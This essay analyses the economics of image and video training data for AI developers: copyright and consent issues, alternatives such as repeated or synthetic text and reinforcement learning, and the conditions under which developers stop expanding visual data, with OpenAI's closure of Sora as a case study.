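These claims could be more dangerous for developers than ordinary copyright claims, because a developer that proves its training was fair use might still be liable for the download. The Act sets minimum damages of $200 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each download as a separate act, 10 million videos would cost a developer at least $2 billion.

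That allows a rough cost comparison between scraping and licensing. An average YouTube video lasts 615 seconds, so licensing one at $60 an hour would cost about $10. Licensing is cheaper if the developer thinks it has more than a 5% chance of having to pay $200 for each video it scrapes. At $10 an hour, the threshold falls below 1%. The real threshold is higher because only owners who take part in a suit can collect, and courts may decide that the cipher doesn't qualify for protection. So far the suits have added risk and legal fees but haven't stopped the scraping.

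### What platforms can refuse

A platform can make scraping harder for everyone by restricting downloads. Restrictions did not stop Hochlehnert's team from downloading its 80 million videos. But Epoch AI estimates that YouTube holds most of the world's online video, and YouTube's owner, Google, competes with the developers that want the footage. If Google blocked downloads effectively and declined to sell access, other developers would lose far more video than any film studio or record label could withhold.

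Google could continue to use the videos itself, as Meta has used public Instagram and Facebook posts. Owning a platform doesn't remove every copyright problem, though. Someone who uploads a wedding video can give the platform permission to use their own footage, but not the song playing in the background. Licensed archives can have the same problem. Veritone told Streaming Media that the rights to sport are simpler to clear than the rights to scripted programmes.

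### Consent from the people on camera

Commissioned video avoids most copyright disputes because the developer can buy the rights from the person filming. But a camera worn at home or at work also records people who never agreed to take part. Shao notes that these may include coworkers and passers-by.

Companies deal with this by adding steps to the recording process. Reka's contractors must either get other adults' agreement to be filmed or keep them out of the frame. Reka removes locations, device identifiers and recording times, runs automatic checks for personal information and promises to take down anything it has missed. But its licence lets anyone redistribute the videos, so Reka can't remove every copy. *AoE* (2026) describes a phone app that has contributors cut out sensitive frames and approve each clip before uploading it.

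Shift, a service owned by the German start-up MicroAGI, offers residents free cleaning or cooking if they let the workers film it. The Free Press article *I Lent My Apartment to an AI Company* reports that a cleaner said software would blur any faces. The workers reportedly earn about $30 an hour, so each hour of video costs at least that much before processing.

The people filming may not always know what they have agreed to. Mark Graham, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, says many don't understand how companies use their recordings, according to Inc. Russia. Two of the start-ups in its article, Mecka AI and Human Archive, did not explain how they obtain consent from workers hired through partners. Shift said participation was voluntary and that it tells people other laboratories may receive their data.

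These precautions mainly raise the price of filming in private homes, but they could prevent it altogether in some of the places robot developers most want to reach. The Micro1 executive told Yang that robots will need footage from hospitals and nursing homes, where a worker can't easily keep patients out of the picture and some patients can't give consent.

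## What else could the same money and compute buy?

Developers can improve a model's language ability by repeating text, rewriting it or training the model on tasks with checkable answers. All three look cheaper than licensing video, so a developer may stop buying images and video even while that data is still improving its model. The main exception is work on a computer screen, where better vision also makes some of these other methods more effective.

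### Why a positive return isn't enough

Suppose a developer can spend its budget on several things, such as video, rewritten text or practice on coding problems. For each option i, x_i is the amount it has already bought and v_i(x_i) is what that amount is worth to it, in revenue, research progress or customers kept. The value of one more unit, or marginal return, is v_i'(x_i). The cost of that unit, c_i, includes compute, licences and legal risk. The developer adds to option i as long as:

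v_i'(x_i)/c_i ≥ v_j'(x_j)/c_j for every other option j

In words, the next dollar goes wherever it adds the most. Keeping the money is also an option, and returns one dollar per dollar.

Here is an invented example. A developer has $80 million and spends it in blocks of $10 million. The table gives the value of each successive block, in millions of dollars:

| Block | Video | Rewritten text | Practice on checkable tasks |
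|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 24 | 40 |
| Second | 14 | 18 | 34 |
| Third | 12 | 13 | 28 |
| Fourth | 11 | 9 | 22 |
| Fifth | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The eight best blocks are all five practice blocks, two of rewritten text and one of video. A second block of video would improve the model, cost $10 million and earn $14 million, but the developer doesn't buy it because the least valuable block it does buy earns $17 million. With a larger budget, the developer could buy the second video block too. Developers can often raise more money, but chips, electricity and experienced researchers are harder to add quickly.

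### Repeating text

A developer that repeats text pays only for the compute. Experiments that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023 suggested that repetition could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues relied on those experiments but assumed at most a fivefold increase in effective size, because the top of the range would take an impractical number of passes over the data.

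Developers already repeat a lot of training data. Reflection AI trained its open model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were distinct. It used the average piece of code 2.3 times and the average scientific or mathematical text 2.1 times, but left out more than a quarter of the multilingual web text in the collection. Reflection AI probably expected a second pass over good code to help more than a first pass over some of the unused web text.

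Pretraining Beam took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. Assuming a chip costs $4 an hour, training on the 10 trillion repeated tokens cost about $7 million. Licensing video equivalent to 10 trillion text tokens would cost about $1.3 billion at $10 per hour of video, using Epoch AI's rate of 22 tokens a second. Repetition would be cheaper even if a repeated token were worth only a hundredth of a new one.

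Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the actual value in models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. They compared each model that repeated its text with models of the same size that saw only new text:

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

The average value of a repeated token, η, is (U_eq − U)/(D − U), where U is the number of different tokens, D is the total including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of new text that gives the same loss. If two passes over 1 billion tokens work as well as 1.9 billion new tokens, η is 0.9. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to half after about 2.7(D/N)^0.24 passes, where N is the number of parameters. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300.

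*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) is less encouraging. In its experiments on models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, repeated tokens lost value as models grew and as the ratio of tokens to parameters rose. Chai and Xiong found instead that model size hardly matters at a given ratio, and that repeats become more valuable as the ratio rises.

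The disagreement matters a lot for a model like Beam, which saw about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. Qin's formula implies that each of Beam's repeated tokens was worth roughly 30% of a new one. Chai and Xiong's formula implies that repeats keep at least half their value for about 14 passes, and Beam averaged fewer than two. Both estimates are extrapolations, since Beam has about 40 times as many active parameters as the largest model behind Qin's formula and 65 times as many as the largest behind Chai and Xiong's.

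Chai and Xiong estimated the value of repeated data more directly, from measured losses. Qin's team inferred it from a fitted formula, where a small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the value. Qin's formula also assumes that repetition never makes a model worse, but it did in about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could check.

Better training methods may get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford team trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With ordinary methods, the models eventually overfitted: they memorised the training text and got worse at predicting other text. The team then used much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. It estimated that this combination could match the best ordinary training with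 about a fifth of the data.

The gain was larger when the team trained existing models further on mathematics. Averaged models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion. *q0* (2026) reports a similar result on simple science and everyday physics questions, where many passes over 100 million tokens gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training on 14 to 16 times as much text.

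These datasets are very small. DeepSeek V4-Pro's dataset is 165,000 times larger than the Stanford team's, and nobody has published a comparable test near that scale. Running several models for every answer would also be expensive, although the Stanford team trained one small model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

### Making the model larger

Villalobos and colleagues expected that training larger models on a fixed amount of text could help as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. The Chinchilla law roughly explains why. In a compute-optimal run, limited model size and limited data add about equally to the loss. An enormous model removes the first contribution and leaves the second, which halves the part of the loss that scaling can remove. That part falls roughly as C^−0.15, where C is compute, so halving it by scaling model and data together would take 2^(1/0.15), or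 about 100, times as much compute.

Enlarging only the model is less efficient. Villalobos's team calculated that this approach would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute and would sustain slowing progress for three to six years. A larger model also costs more each time someone uses it.

The calculation leaves out overfitting, which can set in much earlier. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition depends on this quantity, where R is the number of passes:

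z = (R − 1)N/U

If the amount of text stays the same, doubling the model's size doubles z. In the fitted results, a developer with 500 million different tokens would do best with a 164-million-parameter model and 5.3 passes over the data. Using more compute for a larger model or more passes would make the model worse.

Stronger weight decay postpones the problem. In the Stanford experiments, ordinary training gave a worse result with 1.4 billion parameters than with 600 million, but with stronger weight decay the loss kept falling:

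L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is about 0.035, so even an infinitely large model would gain very little more from the same 200 million tokens.

### Training on text that models write

The simplest way to make synthetic text is to have a model rewrite a web page as questions and answers, a table or clearer prose. The developer then trains on both versions. According to Qin and colleagues' summary of earlier work, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that models trained five to ten times faster when rewritten text made up about 30% of the training data.

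Faster training saves compute, but it doesn't show that rewriting can replace new text. Qin's team tested that more directly by having a 1.7-billion-parameter model write up to 16 versions of each document. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula implies that unlimited rewriting would help a 600-million-parameter model at most as much as adding new text equal to 0.7 times the original. At 7 billion parameters, the figure falls to 0.03, which is why they expect rewriting to stop helping at about that size.

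That prediction may be too pessimistic. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that its rewritten text beat a rival synthetic dataset by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so careful rewriting still made a difference at the largest size. The comparison was with other synthetic text, though, and DatologyAI sells data preparation. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that long synthetic documents lowered loss more than simple rewrites did, and that the gains showed fewer signs of levelling off.

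Developers could spend the money and compute on synthetic text, which models can already generate in large quantities. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Rare facts and unusual ways of writing are likely to disappear first. Mixing in human text and deliberately varying the synthetic text both reduce the problem.

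Checking the output also helps, where it is possible. To make programming exercises, Reflection AI had a model remove a working feature from software and describe what was missing. The company kept an exercise only if the tests failed without the feature and passed once the original code was restored. There is no similar test for an essay about grief, so the method works best in mathematics, programming and games.

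### Practising on tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes this as a kind of synthetic data generation, because the developer uses compute to find good examples and then trains on them.

Reinforcement learning now uses a lot of compute. Reflection AI ran it for four weeks on 10,500 chips, which is at least 1.7 times the chip time it used for pretraining. The difference in the number of calculations is probably smaller, because Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that reinforcement learning makes up most of the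 work at Scale AI, which sells training data to customers including Google DeepMind and Meta. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) credit reinforcement learning with major recent gains.

Beam made more than 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks, and its scores were still rising at the end of the run. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, its success rate rose from 35% to 41% in the last fifth of the run, after the team added harder tasks. Some of the learning carried over to finding information on the web, where Beam's test score rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had practised any searching.

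At $4 per chip-hour, the chips for this run would cost about $28 million. The same money would license 2.8 million hours of video at $10 an hour, equivalent to about 0.2 trillion text tokens at Epoch AI's conversion rate. That is less than 1% of Beam's pretraining data, so a developer that wants a better coding model has little reason to choose the video. But the $28 million doesn't include the cost of the tasks, and Reflection AI found that good ones from outside suppliers were expensive. It started with several million tasks and discarded most of them, often because they were too easy, impossible or open to cheating.

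Each new skill also needs its own tasks, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that writing the examples and marking schemes for one skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Reinforcement learning still depends on good pretraining, because a model that never produces a correct solution gets no reward to learn from.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied that dependence with models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles through reinforcement learning. For their smallest model (20 million parameters), the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Models with more pretraining also improved faster with practice, and the team saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model.

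Reinforcement learning made the chess models' first attempts more reliable. For the larger models, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and additional pretraining often raised that chance more. If large language models behave similarly, developers can spend a growing share of their budget on reinforcement learning and still benefit from new pretraining data.

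A developer can also let a finished model think for longer before it answers. Epoch AI thinks this is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking time. But the developer pays for the extra thinking every time somebody asks a question.

### Which methods also work for images and video

Repeating pictures of common subjects works, as the Google experiment showed, but repeating pictures of rare subjects is a poor substitute for new ones. Video may lose its value after fewer repeats. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses value faster when repeated, and successive video frames are very predictable, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of video.

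Synthetic images are cheap to make when software can draw them exactly, as it can with charts and web pages. Li's team showed that a video generator can learn about gravity from simulated scenes. Both methods add visual training data and reduce the need to buy real footage.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely to increase demand for visual data. An agent that books a flight has to read the screen, and a checker can easily tell whether it booked the right one. But *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that computer use has improved more slowly than coding, and gives several reasons:

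- Models see less good multimodal data than text in pretraining.
- Video quickly fills the context window, which is the amount of material a model can consider at once.
- Thousands of agents can practise on identical copies of a program, but a shopping site would detect and block them. Developers have to build imitations of popular websites, which takes a lot of work.

More visual pretraining could address the first problem, but it wouldn't make websites easier to copy. According to the essay, the difficulty of copying them is underrated, so a developer might do better to spend its next million dollars on imitation websites than on images.

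When weak vision limits what a model gains from practice, the simple rule undervalues visual data because it values each option separately. Suppose the second block of video in the invented example also raised the value of the first four blocks of practice by $4 million in total. That block of video would then be worth $18 million rather than $14 million, and the developer would buy it instead of the fifth block of practice.

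None of the text methods can replace footage in training a video generator, because rewritten text cannot show a model how a horse moves. The developer therefore has to decide whether a better video generator would earn more than a better coding agent built with the same chips.

### Will investment slow when text runs short?

The pessimistic argument is that natural text is unusually valuable because people have already picked out what matters and put it into words. Pictures and rewritten text add less per unit of compute, so each new model is a smaller improvement on the last. Training runs cost so much that investors will pay for larger ones only if they expect large improvements. New methods could help, but research takes an unpredictable amount of time, so there is no reason to expect them to be ready just as the text runs out.

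The other side points out that developers saw the shortage coming years ahead and had both the money and the motive to prepare. They can train on good text more times, recover pages that crude filters discard, and help models learn more from each document.

Reflection AI's work provides some evidence for this. It found that standard quality filters would have removed about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 80% to 88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming text that it kept from the web. It also used software to extract text from PDFs on a very large scale. The 1.8 trillion tokens saved are a real gain, but they make up only 13% of Beam's unique tokens, and a developer can fix its filters only once.

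Optimists seem to have the stronger case for the next few years. Developers have several ways to keep improving models, and Beam was still improving at the end of what Reflection AI believes is one of the largest reinforcement learning runs by any open developer. Pessimists may be right about pretraining in the longer run. The best results with scarce text come from tiny datasets, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish enough to show whether their methods work at full scale.

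If the text methods work well, developers have less reason to use video as a substitute for text, even with plenty of money to spend. If those methods fail, video becomes more attractive by comparison, but the gains from each new model shrink, and the budget may shrink too. In that case, a developer could spend a larger share of its money on multimodal data and still buy less of it.

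## Under what conditions would developers stop?

Developers will probably stop expanding their image and video data at different times, often because they have better uses for their chips. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, for this reason in 2026, while Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou kept theirs running. The whole industry would probably stop only if AI investment collapsed or if more data no longer improved any useful ability, and neither has happened.

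### Four meanings of stopping

When people say that a developer has given up on video, they could mean any of these:

- **The total stops growing.** The developer trains each new model on no more multimodal data than the last one.
- **The share falls.** Multimodal data makes up a smaller part of training, although the amount may still be growing.
- **One developer leaves one product.** It closes a video generator, for example, but may still train its other models on images and video.
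- **Effort moves to specialised models.** Developers of general assistants stop adding footage, while companies that make video generators or robots add more.

The visual share of training data can fall while the total amount of visual data grows. Suppose a developer trains one model on 18 trillion text tokens and 2 trillion visual tokens, and the next on 47 trillion text tokens and 3 trillion visual tokens. The visual share falls from 10% to 6%, but the amount of visual data rises by half.

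### How Sora ended

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and released an improved model, Sora 2, with its own app on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described training on large amounts of video as a major step towards AI that understands the physical world. The app, which let people put themselves into short videos, reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

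Monthly downloads of OpenAI's Sora app fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to data from the research firm Appfigures in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Jin and Toonkel (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal's *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* that the number of users peaked at roughly a million soon after launch and then fell below 500,000.

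Estimates of Sora's cost differ widely. The highest is $15 million a day, which Forbes calculated in November 2025. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly burning 15m a day to power Sora video app* (2025), Forbes assumed that a quarter of 4.5 million users each post ten videos a day and that each video costs $1.30 to generate.

4.5 million × 0.25 × 10 × $1.30 = $14.6 million

This figure is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that 1.1 million people posted every day, which is more users than the app had at its peak. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. At $1.30 a video, that would pay for about 770,000 videos a day, or about one and a half for each of 500,000 users, which is much more believable.

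The Sora app took in an estimated $2.1 million from in-app purchases, equal to about two days of losses. But according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, so the in-app purchases understate what it earned.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. A shortage of chips mattered more than Sora's losses, which at a million dollars a day came to about $90 million a quarter, less than 1% of the $10.9 billion operating loss that OpenAI reportedly made in a later quarter. OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed computing power for the coding and business products that would use it, a market where Anthropic was ahead. Sora's researchers were also about to train a new video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled it after working out the cost.

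OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC, "We just are facing a lack of compute," as quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. She added that OpenAI's decision to leave video was "not a 'never'".

Disney then dropped its plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and no money changed hands. Losing the deal probably had little effect on OpenAI's supply of training data. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes a plan to train on Disney footage, but when the companies signed the deal, Jacobs reported in *Disney strikes $1 billion deal with OpenAI* that it covered characters and did not let OpenAI train on Disney's films.

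### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April and scheduled the end of API access for 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company said Sora's research team would work on simulating the world to advance robotics. OpenAI also prepared to collect its own robot data. Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026) counted 27 robotics vacancies at OpenAI in September, up from 11 in May. Some of these jobs were for running a large site where real robots would operate continuously and record what they did.

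Two months later, OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. According to the company's explanation, reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), its researchers had expected at the start of the year to build robot models on systems like Sora, but then found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. OpenAI says it is still committed to robotics and is developing a humanoid robot. It is unclear how much of the world-simulation research continues.

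Sora may return at another company. In October, OpenAI was in talks to give a film start-up access to the model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). The start-up's founders include Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of the studio DreamWorks, and Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora. OpenAI would receive a stake in the start-up, but Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026) notes that neither side had announced an agreement. The start-up also plans to train its own video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*.

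Sora is therefore a case of one developer leaving one product, although OpenAI cancelled its next video model as well as closing the app. OpenAI still builds general models that interpret images, and nobody outside the company knows whether the visual data used to train them has grown or shrunk, in total or as a share of all training data. The evidence of a move towards specialised models is mixed. Peebles has left a general laboratory for a specialised film company, while OpenAI's robotics work has moved away from specialisation.

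OpenAI's main rivals stayed in video. When OpenAI announced Sora's closure, its best video model ranked 19th on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) points out that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou each own a large video platform, while OpenAI does not.

Owning a platform can't be essential, since investors have also backed video start-ups without one. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described the field in October as "enjoying a quiet renaissance". The difference between OpenAI and Kuaishou may owe as much to what else each company could do with its chips as to whether it owns a platform. OpenAI had a coding business that badly needed them, while Kuaishou has no comparable business competing with Kling.

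### When chips are scarcer than data

A developer is short of chips rather than data when it has more footage to train on but would gain more by using its chips for something else. OpenAI has already reached that point, and others may follow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold, although they say the two are difficult to compare.

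A shortage like this threatens video generators more than it threatens training on video. At $1.30 for ten seconds, an hour of generated clips costs $468. Training a language model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro on an hour of existing footage, sampled at Emu3.5's low frame rate, costs about 41 cents in chip time. A video generator costs more to train because it needs many more frames, and its developer also pays for every clip a customer requests. An assistant that only has to understand video avoids the cost of generating clips. If a chip shortage forces a developer to shut down its generator, though, the developer loses its strongest commercial reason to collect more footage.

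A chip shortage would stop only some developers, starting with those that have a more profitable product to run. Specialised companies would pay more for computing but might gain customers from the developers that left. Those developers could return if new data centres were built or if generating video became cheaper. Epoch AI projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. If demand for coding agents grows even faster than this spending, developers may still delay work on video.

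### When buyers are satisfied or gains level off

A product stops needing more data when improving its model would no longer attract or keep enough customers to cover the cost. Reading documents and charts may be closest to this point. Video generation is further away, because Kling's largest customers can easily switch to a better model.

Sora's users may have left for another reason. Jin and Toonkel report that people who got into the app marvelled at it, yet most of its audience soon disappeared. A better model might not have brought them back. Film-makers have more demanding uses for video, but OpenAI decided to close Sora only weeks before it could have licensed it to studios, so the closure is weak evidence of what professionals would pay. If some buyers were satisfied, only the developers serving them would have reason to stop, and a rival could restart the competition by offering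 something new, such as much longer clips.

Gains from more data can also level off while customers still want a better product. This has happened with common visual skills in small models, but the developer of the robot model Dyna-2 reported improvement up to a million hours of human video. Developers could detect a plateau by training their largest models on successively bigger datasets and checking whether the abilities they sell stop improving, but they rarely publish such tests.

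Jin and Toonkel report that some OpenAI researchers were surprised by how many chips the Sora team received, because its tools neither earned much money nor improved the company's language models. That fits the experiments in which visual data did little to improve performance on plain text. But the Sora team worked separately from the researchers who built ChatGPT's language models, so its work did not properly test adding video to a language model's training.

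Developers would stop scaling image, audio and video data if the ability they sell plateaued. All developers would stop if every ability plateaued, but no published evidence points to this. Larger models or better training objectives could restart the gains after a plateau, and some skills appear suddenly after a long period without progress.

### When models need fewer recordings

Better training methods could let a model learn as much from one hour of video as it now learns from five. It might seem that developers would then need only a fifth of the data, but the scaling law suggests a smaller cut. If each token becomes as useful as k tokens are now, the data penalty, B/D^β, becomes:

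B/(kD)^β

The developer keeps adding tokens until the value of the next small reduction in this penalty equals the cost of another token. If the cost, the model's size and the value of lower loss stay the same, the best amount of data follows this rule:

D ∝ k^(−β/(1 + β))

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* estimates a β of 0.51 for vision, at which a fivefold improvement in efficiency cuts the best amount of data by about 42%. This reduction is large but happens only once, and a developer whose visual dataset doubles every year would return to its previous size in less than ten months. A new method would affect every developer once it became known, but it would probably slow the growth of data rather than end it.

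The best sign that developers may need fewer recordings comes from robotics. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of tasks in an Nvidia robot simulation without fine-tuning on robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised model on the test's leaderboard scored 51.0%, although Nvidia did not run that model itself in the same comparison.

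| Model | Success rate | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent | 74.8% | $36.40 per successful task |
| GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot directly | 66.3% | $1.96 per successful task, 18.56 seconds per decision |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision |

A robot can't wait 18 seconds to react when a cup starts to slip. Huxiu also reports that GPT-6 succeeded only 10% of the time on jigsaw tasks that require precise contact and force control. General models may already reduce the need for recordings that teach a robot what to do, but robots still seem to need data on how to touch and hold things. OpenAI's recruitment for its data-collection site suggests it thought so too, at least in September.

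Developers would also switch from recordings to simulated or generated video if it cost less and a model trained on it did as well in the real world as one trained on more recordings. Artificial screenshots and charts and some robot simulations already meet both conditions for particular tasks. Open-ended generated video does not seem close to meeting them. At Sora's estimated cost in 2025, an hour of generated video would cost about twice as much as an hour of the most expensive footage in recent licensing deals and 47 times as much as the cheapest. A robot trained on generated video could also learn its errors about gravity.

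Generating video could quickly become cheaper, and the physics in generated video may become more realistic. Developers would then stop buying recordings but keep training on multimodal data. This would hurt companies that sell footage more than companies that sell chips. Developers would return to recordings if models trained on generated scenes failed in real ones.

### When courts or owners close access

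A court could stop a developer by ordering it to destroy its dataset or by requiring licences it can't afford. So far, copyright suits have mostly caused costs and delays. Disney and other studios began legal action against ByteDance in February 2026 over its video model Seedance 2.0, according to Information Age. ByteDance reportedly postponed a worldwide release in March while its lawyers and engineers worked to prevent further infringement. It has since released Seedance 2.5.

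A ruling against scraping would harm companies that own video platforms less than other developers, and a ruling in only one country might just move training elsewhere. The law would stop every developer only if courts or legislators in all the main AI-producing countries required licences and owners refused to sell them, which isn't close to happening. Technical barriers could come sooner, because Google can make YouTube harder to download without a court's permission. If those barriers stopped other developers, affordable licences would let them resume.

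### When investment falls

A steep fall in investment could affect every developer at once. Kling and most world-model companies depend on investors to cover their losses, and OpenAI is trying to complete a funding round before a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. The Week's *OpenAI* recounts that when Sora closed, the Financial Times columnist Robin Wigglesworth suggested the failure might mark the start of the AI bubble's deflation.

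Investors were still funding AI video four months later, when they put about $2.8 billion into Kling. Epoch AI found that spending by the largest cloud companies also rose, from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Spending can change quickly, so these figures don't rule out a fall next year.

In a crash, unprofitable companies would have to cut back first. Google could pay for video training with income from its other businesses, but its shareholders might object if the rest of the industry were cutting back. A crash is the condition most likely to stop every developer, but the stop might not be permanent. Chips and the assets of failed start-ups would become cheaper, so surviving companies could later resume at a lower cost.

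### Why developers might continue anyway

Rivalry can lead developers to spend more on data than the improvement is worth to the industry as a whole. In a standard economic model of a contest, several companies compete for a market that only one of them will win, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If V is the value of the market and n is the number of equally capable companies, each does best by spending:

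V(n − 1)/n²

For a market worth $1 billion, two companies would spend $250 million each, or half the market's value in total. Five would spend $160 million each, or 80% in total. If all five spent a tenth as much, each would have the same chance of winning and keep more money. None wants to cut its spending alone, because that would lower its chance of winning.

Real markets can have several winners, and the companies in them are rarely equal. A developer that has fallen far behind must spend more than its rivals for the same chance of winning, so leaving may be its best choice. The Decoder judged that OpenAI would have had to invest heavily just to keep up in video. Competition with Anthropic also gave OpenAI a reason to leave video, because every chip it used for Sora was unavailable for that competition.

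Past investment is a weaker reason to continue. The money is gone whether or not the developer continues, but executives may be reluctant to admit that a large project has failed. This reluctance has limits, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the Sora app's launch to ChatGPT's but closed the app six months later. A company preparing to sell shares has more reason than usual to cut its losses. OpenAI may also recover some of Sora's value by exchanging access to it for a stake in the film start-up.

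Earlier spending makes some further training cheaper. A developer that already holds a video collection has the storage, software and experienced staff, so it pays mainly for chips when it reuses the footage. This gives it a good reason to train new models on old video, but much less reason to pay $10 or more for each new hour of footage.

The hope of a late breakthrough is harder to dismiss as a reason to continue. Suppose another year of scaling costs $300 million and a breakthrough would be worth $10 billion. Continuing is worthwhile if the spending raises the chance of a breakthrough by more than 3 percentage points. Nobody can reliably measure such a small increase, and the people best placed to estimate it often work on the project. OpenAI said Sora 2 might be the "GPT-3.5 moment" for video, referring to the model behind the original ChatGPT, but closed the product within seven months.

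A developer can keep much of its chance at a breakthrough without paying for full-scale training every year. It can store its footage, run smaller experiments and start a large run if the results improve. OpenAI seemed to choose something like this in March, when it closed Sora but kept the researchers. The case for waiting for a breakthrough also weakens when another method reaches the same goal first. OpenAI had expected video models to lead to robots, but less than eight months after closing Sora it was relying on a general model instead.
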